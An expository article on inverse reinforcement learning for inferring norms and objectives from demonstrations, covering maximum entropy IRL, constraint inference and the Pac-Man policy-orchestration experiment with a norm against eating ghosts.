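# Inverse reinforcement learning for norm-satisfying and multi-objective behaviour

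## Learning goals and norms from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward which has to balance several conflicting aims takes a lot of trial and error to write by hand, while recordings of people doing the task are often easy to get. In recent years, some researchers have also wanted to recover the norms that people follow (social, legal or moral standards for behaviour) and the objectives they trade off while following them.

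A driver on the way home keeps to the speed limit, prefers scenic roads and wants to arrive soon. An observer with a GPS log sees only the route and the speeds, and can't tell from them that the speed limit is a norm and the choice of scenic roads a preference. The same log fits a driver who would love to speed but fears the fine, and one whose old van can't go any faster. These differences matter when circumstances change, for instance when the van's owner buys a faster car. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a group of drivers on the same roads shares the speed limits and lane boundaries, but some of them want the shortest route and others will go a long way round for a view.

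### The problem and why it has too many answers

The usual model of the driver's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (say, the road segments where the car might be), a set of actions (the turns available at each junction), and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$.

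A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. A demonstration, or expert trajectory, is a recorded sequence of an expert's states and actions. The expert is the person or agent being learned from, and may have only ordinary skill, as a typical driver does.

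Russell first defined the inverse problem formally in 1998, according to *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for it. The task is to find the reward that an agent was optimising, given an MDP without its reward and either the optimal policy or a finite set of trajectories. The paper also characterises the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Any other constant reward explains the data equally well, provided that the agent can't change its total reward by ending an episode early.

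Ng and Russell responded with a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives. Linear programming can make this choice efficiently. The heuristic rules out the zero reward but leaves a deeper problem, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some differences between candidate rewards, such as doubling every reward, are harmless because they never change which policy is best. Others do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states that no demonstration reached. For example, two rewards that agree on every road the driver took can disagree completely about a road the driver never saw. Formal identifiability results, covered later, address how far more data or stronger assumptions can shrink the set of candidate rewards.

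### Linear rewards and matching averages

Most methods restrict the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, that is, measured properties of a state or action:

$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

For the driver, the features might be minutes elapsed, kilometres of scenic road and minutes spent above the speed limit. The designer chooses the features and the algorithm learns their weights $w$. Abbeel and Ng (2004) also used driving to motivate this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well, because they would have to put exact numbers on following distance, speed, lane changes and closeness to pedestrians.

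Linearity buys something useful. The value of a policy becomes $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]$ is the policy's vector of feature expectations: how much of each feature it accumulates on average, with later amounts discounted. Suppose that a learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. Then for any true weights $w^*$ of length at most 1,

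$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_E$ stands for the expert's feature expectations. The learner does about as well as the expert by the expert's own reward without ever finding out what that reward is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm gets there by repeated guessing:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
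3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

They proved that the loop ends after on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds, and that the number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee grows a little faster than the number of features. The output is a list of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can choose among them at random, with probabilities set so that the average is close to the expert's.

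Matching feature counts can already make a policy follow a norm. If minutes above the speed limit is one of the features and the driver never speeds, the driver's count is zero, and a policy that matches it exactly never speeds either. A policy that matches it only to within $\varepsilon$ may speed a little. But the guarantee covers only behaviour in the same MDP, on the same roads. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward, so there is no reason to trust the weight it gives to speeding when the roads change. And if speeding is not among the features, matching the others does not guarantee that the policy avoids it.

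### Maximum entropy IRL

Matching averages leaves ties. A driver who covers five scenic kilometres on every trip has the same average as one who covers ten on half of the trips and none on the others. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, broke the ties with a principle from statistics: of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the observed feature counts, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those counts. In a deterministic MDP, where each action has one certain outcome, that distribution has a simple form. With $f(\tau)$ for the total features along a trajectory $\tau$,

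$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f(\tau')}.$$

Under the model, trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The expert therefore no longer has to be perfect, because an inferior route is only unlikely, whereas a strict assumption of optimality would make it impossible.

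Learning means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log-likelihood $L$ over the demonstrations is

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid w)\, f(\tau),$$

the average feature counts in the data, $\tilde f$, minus the counts that the model currently predicts. If the drivers in the data cover more scenic road than the model expects, the scenic weight goes up. When the two agree the gradient is zero and learning stops, which brings back Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. Listing every possible route to compute the sum is hopeless, because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the possible end states to get the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

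A driver chooses between two routes home that differ only in that one is scenic, and takes the scenic one 80% of the time. If the scenic route has a feature value of 1 and the other has 0, the features they share cancel, and the model's probability of the scenic route is $e^w/(e^w+1)$, where $w$ is the learned weight. Starting from $w=0$, the model predicts 50%, so the gradient is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and the weight rises. At $w=1$, the prediction is 73% and the gradient has shrunk to about 0.07. The gradient reaches zero when $e^w$ equals 4, the observed odds of taking the scenic route, so $w = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

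That number is mainly useful when compared with other weights, because the comparison shows how much of one thing the driver would trade for another. Suppose the weight of a minute's delay, estimated from other trips, is −0.1. Scenery is then worth roughly 14 minutes to this driver, and if roadworks make the scenic route ten minutes slower, the model predicts that the driver will still take it about 60% of the time.

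If the 80% were 100%, no finite weight would fit, because raising $w$ would always make the data slightly more probable. The same is true of a norm that the driver never breaks. In practice something has to hold large weights down, and the fitting procedure that Ziebart and colleagues used has such an effect built in. The size of the learned weight then depends on how strongly large weights are held down and on the amount of data as much as on the driver, so a weight of 6 on keeping to the limit may just mean that the log was short.

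Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, collected over twelve weeks and covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as a deterministic MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. They described each path by 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road, by speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival IRL model. The margin over the best rival is small, but IRL had not been applied to real, noisy behaviour at this scale before. None of the 22 features records whether the taxi kept to the speed limit, so no set of weights could have expressed that norm, even if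 the drivers followed it.

The simple formula has a known flaw when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can reach its goal by a longer, certain path or try a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities gives a model that treats the lucky outcome as one the agent can choose, with a penalty of only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 units of reward. With steep enough discounting, the model then predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, even though its expected return is very poor. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL fixes this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, each conditioned on what the agent knew at the time. The two versions are equivalent in deterministic settings.

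The approach is still used. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it, including feature matching, to payment fraud. Adversarial IRL also developed from the same model. It trains a neural network to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, then recovers the reward from that network.

### Three places to put a norm

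So far a norm has been one more feature with a weight. That is a choice, and there are alternatives.

A norm can be a **constraint** on permitted behaviour. Shah and colleagues represent a hard constraint, one that never gives way, as a set $C$ of forbidden states. A trajectory that enters $C$ has probability zero, and $Z$ sums only over the trajectories that stay out:

$$P(\tau \mid w, C) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}\,\mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ avoids } C]}{Z(w, C)}.$$

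For the speed limit, each state would have to include the car's speed as well as its position. Removing forbidden trajectories also changes the learner's estimate of the driver's objectives. Suppose that speeding would save the driver ten minutes on every trip, but the driver never does it. A learner with only time and scenery as features can explain this only by giving time a very low weight. If speeding trajectories are excluded, the learner estimates that weight from choices among legal trips and can detect the driver's preference for shorter ones. The main reason to infer norms and objectives together is that an unrecognised norm distorts the estimate of the objectives.

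A norm can also be a **logical rule** about whole trajectories, such as "never exceed the limit" or "after an accident, stay until help arrives". The second rule depends on the order of events, so a feature of the current state can't express it unless the designer adds a memory of past events to the state. People can read and debate such a rule, and a program can check a trajectory against it. But somebody usually has to write the rule, or at least the vocabulary for it, and a rule alone doesn't specify what to do when it conflicts with another.

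Finally, a norm can be **one reward among several**. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), the agent receives some rewards directly from its environment but must learn one hidden objective, the norm, from demonstrations alone. The agent can then break the norm when the other rewards outweigh it. If the penalty is 5 units for speeding and 0.1 for each minute of delay, the agent speeds whenever doing so saves more than 50 minutes. A soft constraint also carries a penalty that the agent may accept when enough is at stake.

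Whether that is a defect depends on the norm. Most people would want the driver to break the speed limit when a passenger is dying, but not when late for dinner. A hard constraint forbids speeding in both cases. A finite penalty can produce the right behaviour in both, but only if the rest of the reward accounts for the difference in stakes. A reward based only on travel time and scenery can't do this because it has no term for the passenger's life.

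### Several objectives at once

Once a norm is one reward among several, the natural model is a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). It is an MDP in which each step yields a vector of rewards, one for each objective, so a policy's value is a vector too. To choose between policies, somebody has to say how the objectives combine. Linear scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results:

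$$R_w(s,a) = w_1R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_dR_d(s,a).$$

A weighted sum of objectives has the same form as the linear reward in IRL, with objectives in place of features, so IRL methods carry over easily. Two drivers can face the same vector of rewards and differ only in the weights they give its components.

Some policies can be compared without choosing weights for the objectives. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A policy that isn't Pareto-optimal is a poor choice for anyone who values all the objectives, whatever weights they give them. The convex coverage set contains the Pareto-optimal policies that are best under linear scalarisation for at least one choice of non-negative weights. It may leave out some Pareto-optimal policies.

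Suppose that a driver has three policies, with values for prompt arrival and scenery in that order:

| Policy | Prompt arrival | Scenery | Value with weights $w$ and $1-w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| Coast road | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | $4$ |

The compromise is Pareto-optimal because the motorway scores higher on arrival but lower on scenery, and the coast road does the reverse. However, no weights select it. For any $w$ between 0 and 1, at least one of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the better of the two extreme policies scores at least 5, while the compromise always scores 4. The convex coverage set therefore contains only the motorway and the coast road. If the compromise were worth (6,6), it would be the best policy for every $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

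One objection to the compromise is that mixing policies, as Abbeel and Ng do, gives a better average result. If a driver tosses a fair coin before each trip and takes the motorway on heads and the coast road on tails, the expected value is (5,5), which beats the compromise's (4,4) on both objectives. The compromise is therefore not Pareto-optimal when such mixtures are allowed. But (5,5) is an average over many trips, and each trip is still either all speed or all scenery, so the coin is no substitute for the compromise if the driver wants every trip to be tolerable on both counts. Mixing is even harder to justify when one of the objectives is a norm, because few people would accept a car that obeys the law completely on half its journeys and ignores it on the rest.

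An observer who assumes a linear reward will misread a driver who prefers the compromise. Non-negative weights can't make the compromise best, but a learner that allows negative weights can find some that do. With a weight of −1 on each objective, the compromise scores −8, while the motorway and the coast road both score −10. The learned reward describes a driver who dislikes both prompt arrival and scenery, and a car that optimised it on a new map would favour slow, ugly roads.

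## Switching between a lawful and a greedy policy: Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player steers a character through a maze to eat dots while ghosts chase it. Each dot earns 10 points, and clearing the maze earns 500. The player loses 1 point for every step, and if a ghost catches Pac-Man, the player loses 500 points and the game ends. When Pac-Man eats one of the maze's two capsules, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

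Noothigattu and colleagues added a norm against eating ghosts to Pac-Man. Eating ghosts earns points, so an agent that learns only from the score will break the norm. The agent has to learn the norm from recorded games by a player who does not eat ghosts.

The method trains two policies separately. It learns a lawful policy, $\pi_C$, from the recorded games through IRL, and a greedy policy, $\pi_R$, from the game score through ordinary reinforcement learning. An orchestrator chooses which policy controls Pac-Man at each step.

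### Learning the lawful policy

The demonstrations were synthetic. Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred human players, but they trained a policy on the game score with a 1,000-point penalty for eating a ghost. To imitate human error, they made it take a random action 3% of the time. They used a hundred of its games as demonstrations.

For the IRL step they used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with a reward built from four features: the number of dots eaten in a step, whether Pac-Man wins, the number of ghosts eaten, and whether Pac-Man loses. Apart from the cost of each step, these are exactly the events the game scores. The learner was therefore given the right features, including one for the forbidden act of eating ghosts, and only had to find their four weights.

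To check whether the algorithm would recover the game's own scoring, they also ran it on 100 games played by the greedy policy.

| Event | Points in the game | Weight learned from greedy play | Weight learned from lawful play | Lawful weight, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot eaten | 10 | 0.00244 | 0.00284 | 2.7 |
| Game won | 500 | 0.13880 | 0.05507 | 53 |
| Ghost eaten | 200 | 0.28249 | −0.97059 | −930 |
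| Game lost | −500 | −0.94917 | −0.23434 | −225 |

The last column shows the lawful weights rescaled so that their absolute values add up to 1,210, as those of the game's own points do. Noothigattu and colleagues rescaled the weights in roughly this way before using them.

They describe the weights learned from greedy play as almost equivalent to the true weights, in the sense that both lead to nearly the same best policy. The values themselves are quite different, since a win is worth two and a half ghosts in the game but only about half a ghost under the learned weights. This result is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which guarantees good behaviour but not recovery of the true reward.

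The weights learned from lawful play penalize eating ghosts heavily, as they should, but the size of the penalty is no more reliable. Under these weights, eating one ghost cancels out about 18 wins, compared with at most two under the reward that produced the demonstrations.

The learned "constraint" reward also mixes the norm with the goal of winning. The demonstrator was trying to win as well as to spare the ghosts, so dots and wins have positive weights and losing has a negative one. This helps in the experiment, because a policy that maximises the reward plays a decent game of Pac-Man. It would make the norm harder to transfer to another task, because the reward for dots would transfer with it.

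Ordinary reinforcement learning on the rescaled reward then produced the lawful policy. Over 100 games, it scored 1,268.52 on average and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. An agent that eats no ghosts can score at most about 1,370. It gets 970 points for the 97 dots and 500 for winning, and loses at least 100 points for the steps taken.

The learned norm worked about as well as a written one. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) had a program check each move of a "vegan" Pac-Man against explicit rules. Their agent also ate about 0.03 ghosts per game over 1,000 games, though the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ. The paper also tests a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, which may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. Noothigattu and colleagues' four features couldn't express that norm because they count ghosts without regard to colour. Hatschka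 and colleagues add that it is unclear how policy orchestration could enforce more complex sets of norms, such as those with a duty that arises only after the agent breaks another.

### The greedy policy and the orchestrator

The greedy policy is trained with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action and corrects the estimate after every step. The estimate is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest dot and whether a collision with a ghost is possible. Over 100 games, the greedy policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best score of 2,144. The upper limit is 2,170, which assumes that Pac-Man eats each of the two ghosts once per capsule. The greedy and lawful averages differ by about 400 points, the value of two ghosts.

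The orchestrator is a contextual bandit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, known as arms, and sees only the reward of the one it chose. A contextual bandit also gets some information about the situation before each choice. Here the two policies are the arms, and the context $c$ contains just a constant 1 and Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost. The bandit assumes that the expected reward of arm $k$ is $\mu_k \cdot c$, and learns the weights $\mu_k$ by a method called Thompson sampling:

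1. For each policy, draw a set of weights at random from a Gaussian distribution around the current estimate. The distribution is wide at first and narrows as the bandit gains experience with that policy.
2. Select the policy whose drawn weights predict the higher reward in the current context, and play the action it recommends.
3. Observe the reward and update the estimate for that policy.

The random draw ensures that the bandit keeps trying a policy until it has enough evidence to rule it out.

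The reward in step 3 combines the norm and the game score:

$$r_k(t) = \lambda\left(r^C_t + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\right) + (1-\lambda)\left(r^R_t + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\right).$$

Here $r^C_t$ is the learned reward for the step and $r^R_t$ is the change in the game score. $V^C(s_{t+1})$ is the expected future learned reward if the lawful policy plays from the next state onward, and $V^R(s_{t+1})$ is the expected future score if the greedy policy does. The user sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The orchestrator always plays the greedy policy at 0 and the lawful policy at 1.

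The values of the next state are included because an ordinary bandit treats every choice as self-contained, whereas each move in a maze affects which moves are possible later. If Pac-Man steps into a corridor between two scared ghosts, the step itself breaks no norm, but soon the only way out may be through a ghost. A bandit that counted only immediate rewards would score this step the same as a harmless one. $V^C$ is lower in the corridor because even the lawful policy would probably end up eating a ghost there.

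The formula is still an approximation, because $V^C$ assumes that the lawful policy will play the rest of the game and $V^R$ assumes that the greedy one will, whereas the orchestrator can switch at any step. A step towards a single scared ghost can therefore score well on both, because $V^R$ includes the points for eating the ghost while $V^C$ assumes that Pac-Man will turn away in time.

### An abrupt change in behaviour

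For each of many values of $\lambda$, Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate a lot of ghosts (around two per game, according to Hatschka and colleagues) when $\lambda$ was at most 0.215, and almost none when it was above 0.22.

A rough calculation gives a threshold close to the observed one. With the rescaled weights, eating a ghost contributes $-930\lambda$ from the learned reward and $200(1-\lambda)$ from the score. These cancel at $\lambda = 200/1130$, or about 0.18. The small difference from the observed threshold is unsurprising because the calculation leaves out future values.

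It also suggests why the change is so sudden. A ghost is always worth 200 points, so once $\lambda$ is high enough to make one ghost not worth eating, the same is true of nearly all of them. A designer therefore could not use $\lambda$ in this game to get slightly more compliance with a slightly lower score. The driver who speeds only to save more than 50 minutes, by contrast, faces a different delay on every trip, so raising the penalty would reduce the speeding gradually.

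The number 0.22 means little by itself, because it depends on how the designers scaled the learned reward. Doubling a reward doesn't change an agent's behaviour if it is the only reward, but it can if a designer adds it to another. If Noothigattu and colleagues had doubled the learned weights, the break-even point in the rough calculation would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.10. So $\lambda = 0.2$ doesn't mean that the norm has a fifth of the influence, and a sensible value for one task is of little use in choosing a value for the next. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning $\lambda$ from demonstrations as future work, and the later MORAL method learns the trade-off from people's comparisons of behaviours.

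### The switching rule

At moderate values of $\lambda$ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to play the greedy policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, the lawful policy while any ghost is scared, and the greedy policy again once the ghosts recover. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that Pac-Man can't break the norm when no ghost is scared, so the agent may as well collect points.

The greedy policy is still in control when Pac-Man eats the capsule. Hatschka and colleagues describe a case in which a ghost approaches the same capsule from the side. Pac-Man then eats the capsule and the ghost in quick succession, and a switch to the lawful policy may come too late. The greedy policy has also learned to value capsules partly because they make ghosts edible, so Pac-Man may take a detour to reach a capsule and then switch to a policy that ignores the ghosts.

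The designers made the rule easy to find by giving the bandit only one piece of information about the game, the distance to the nearest scared ghost. They say they kept the context this small to demonstrate the switching behaviour. In a task where nobody knows beforehand which circumstances make the norm relevant, the bandit would need many more features, and the rule it learned could be much harder to read.

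Switching also could add little to the score, because the lawful policy alone was already within about 100 points of the most that a ghost-sparing agent can get. The case for the orchestrator rests on harder tasks. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that human demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but mediocre at the task itself, and that some parts of a task may be too dangerous or costly to demonstrate. An agent could learn those parts through its own trial and error. These reasons are plausible, but the Pac-Man experiment doesn't test them, because its demonstrator is an expert that plays the whole game and errs in 3% of its moves.

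### Combining at the data, reward or policy stage

Noothigattu and colleagues describe two ways to combine the norm and the goal earlier in the process. The first runs IRL on a mixture of the lawful demonstrations and games played by the greedy policy. The second adds the learned reward to the game's reward and trains a single policy on the sum. Both need a number like $\lambda$ to set the balance. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives an example similar to the second, with a Pac-Man agent that receives punishments during training for breaking a written version of the norm.

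Noothigattu and colleagues chose the policy stage because it is easier to interpret. An observer can see which policy is in control at every step and, if the bandit's rule is simple, why. They contrast this with Wu and Lin's ethics shaping, which keeps only one policy and so can't show this. They acknowledge that it may still be hard to explain why either of the two policies chose a particular move.

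The experiment didn't include the other two approaches, so it can't show how much performance is lost in exchange for this transparency. In principle, some is lost. At a junction, for example, the greedy policy might go left to chase a ghost while the lawful policy goes right to get away from it. If the second-best choice for both is to go straight ahead along a row of dots, a policy trained on the combined reward can go straight, but the orchestrator can't, because neither of its policies would choose that move.

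*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging the two policies doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Every weighted average gives the middle action a probability of 1/3, and at least one of the other actions a probability at least as high. The middle action is the compromise, and it can never be the most likely choice, although people often prefer it in such cases.

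Glazier and colleagues therefore tried multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of human choice. In this model, attention moves at random between the two policies' preferences, and support for each action builds up until the agent chooses one. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, this agent reached its goal in fewer steps and violated fewer constraints than one using weighted averages. Some of that advantage may arise because its choices are less random. The averaging agent draws each action directly from the blended probabilities, so it sometimes picks one that is poor under both policies, while longer deliberation tends to filter out such actions.

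### Does the lawful policy count as ethical?

The following year, the research group gave its work a bolder title, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019). Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the method provides no basis for calling the agent's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" across morality, self-interest and other domains.

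Their argument starts from the idea that morality and self-interest are separate standards, since an action can be good for the agent and morally wrong. In reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies the standard. The game score represents Pac-Man's self-interest, so the greedy policy can be called rational. To call a policy moral in the same way, a designer needs a separate moral reward for it to maximise. The reward learned from the demonstrations isn't a purely moral one, because it combines points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. The policy that maximises it is therefore neither the most moral nor the most rational.

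The learned weights support the premise, but the blend is less even than it appears in Knoks and Slavkovik's paper, which misprints the weight on winning as 0.5507, ten times its true value.

The objection matters more for some claims than for others. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues claimed that the agent learns to act within the demonstrated constraints and that an observer can tell which policy is acting. They said the constraints could come from regulations and business guidelines as well as ethical principles. Neither of the two claims needs a purely moral reward, and the average of 0.03 ghosts eaten per game is good evidence for the first. The objection is stronger against the 2019 title, and against reading the learned reward as a measure of how ethical an action is. On that reading, eating a dot would be slightly ethical, and losing the game would be about a quarter as unethical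 as eating a ghost.

Knoks and Slavkovik note that researchers who study norms among interacting agents often just stipulate that certain norms are moral and then judge behaviour by whether it complies. The lawful policy would pass this simpler test in nearly every game. Knoks and Slavkovik set the test aside, so part of the dispute is whether complying with a stipulated norm is enough, or whether the agent's own reward must represent morality separately. They look more favourably on a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function from the start.

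The original method could be partly repaired. Because the learned reward is linear, a designer could keep the weight on eating ghosts and set the other three to zero. The reward would then depend only on the forbidden act, which seems to be what Knoks and Slavkovik ask for. It would not encourage winning, but the orchestrator would use the resulting policy only while ghosts were scared and could leave the rest of the game to the greedy policy. However, someone must already know which feature the norm concerns. The repair also fails when the norm and the goal affect the same feature, because the learned weight then reflects both. This may be true even of eating ghosts, since the game awards 200 points for eating one.

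## Inferring what is forbidden and what is merely discouraged

The reward that Noothigattu and colleagues learned from Pac-Man games mixed the norm with the goal of winning. A learner can avoid this if it is given the goal beforehand, because any behaviour the goal doesn't explain is evidence of something else. If a driver wants to get home quickly but goes the long way round a park every evening, there is probably some reason not to drive through the park.

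Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner takes the demonstrations, a model of the environment and the primary reward (the reward for the task itself), and searches for hard constraints that would explain why the demonstrators passed up reward. It classifies a state as forbidden if demonstrators would probably have used it had they been free to, but none did.

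### Scoring a prohibition

The method uses the maximum entropy model, but with a fixed reward $R$. For $N$ independent demonstrations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$ and a set $C$ of forbidden states, the likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\tau_i)}$$

if no demonstration enters $C$, and zero otherwise. As before, $Z(C)$ sums only over the trajectories that stay out of $C$. The product doesn't depend on $C$, so the best constraint is the one that makes $Z(C)$ as small as possible without ruling out a demonstration.

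Let $p(C)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model gives to trajectories that enter $C$. Forbidding $C$ removes that share of the sum, so $Z(C) = (1-p(C))\,Z(\varnothing)$ and

$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \varnothing)} = \left(\frac{1}{1-p(C)}\right)^{N}.$$

Suppose the unconstrained model assigns 60% probability to routes over a certain bridge, and none of ten recorded trips crosses it. Forbidding the bridge makes every remaining route 2.5 times as probable, so it multiplies the likelihood of the ten trips by $2.5^{10}$, or about 9,500. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 100 in favour of a ban should now give odds of about 95 to 1. If the model assigns those routes only 5% probability, the factor is just 1.7, so the ten trips provide hardly any evidence of a ban.

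The score doesn't depend on why the demonstrators avoided something. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one road, a driver might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because the engine is too weak. The method treats both limits as constraints. It can't distinguish legal limits from physical ones, so someone who wants to learn norms has to separate them afterwards.

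### Greedy search

Maximising the likelihood over all possible sets gives a useless answer, which is to forbid everything that nobody happened to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small candidates (a single state, action or feature) and add them one at a time:

1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, compute the probability that a trajectory from the current model would violate it at least once.
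3. Take the candidate with the highest probability. If adding it would improve the fit by no more than a set threshold, stop.
4. Otherwise add it, update the model and return to step 2.

Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm almost provides the numbers for step 2, but it computes the expected number of visits to each state, so a route that crosses the bridge three times counts three times. Scobee and Sastry changed it to count such a route once.

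Adding the best candidate in each round doesn't always produce the best combination. Finding that combination is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. But after $i$ rounds, the greedy method's constraints are guaranteed to remove at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints could remove. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below 63%.

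Scobee and Sastry base the threshold in step 3 on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over trajectories is from the one in the data. A candidate that removes a share $p$ of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$, which follows from the formula for $Z(C)$. Their preferred threshold of 0.1 therefore stops the search once no candidate would remove more than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

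They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But this means a single trip that misses the bridge is enough for the method to treat the bridge as forbidden, even though 40% of unconstrained drivers would have missed it too. The chance that ten unconstrained trips would all miss it is about one in 9,500.

Their tests fit this pattern. In a 9-by-9 grid where an agent had to cross from one bottom corner to the other, the method proposed many false constraints when it had few demonstrations and a low threshold. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, it found a forbidden feature, action and state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, but an agent whose goal is on the right would almost never make that move anyway.

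They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned the primary reward from people crossing the empty room, then looked for constraints that would explain how the paths changed when the obstacle was there. The method detected the obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others elsewhere.

The method requires every demonstration to respect the constraint. If one trip among thousands crosses the bridge, the likelihood of a ban is zero, no matter how many drivers took a detour. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and suggest relaxing the requirement. Their formula is also exact only for deterministic environments.

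### Replacing the list with a neural network

Greedy search goes through a list of candidates, but there is no such list for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) replaced the search with a neural network, $\zeta(s,a)$, whose output is close to 1 for permitted steps and close to 0 for forbidden ones. The value for a trajectory, $\zeta(\tau)$, is the product of the values of its steps, so a single forbidden step makes the whole trajectory unacceptable. Researchers now use the paper's title, or ICRL for short, as the name of the field.

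Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the network stays fixed and an agent learns a policy that collects as much primary reward as possible while keeping its expected cost, based on $1-\zeta$, within a very small budget. The training algorithm does this by putting a price on violations and raising it for as long as the policy is over budget. In the second stage, the agent runs the policy and the network's parameters $\theta$ change in the direction

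$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \zeta(\tau)\right].$$
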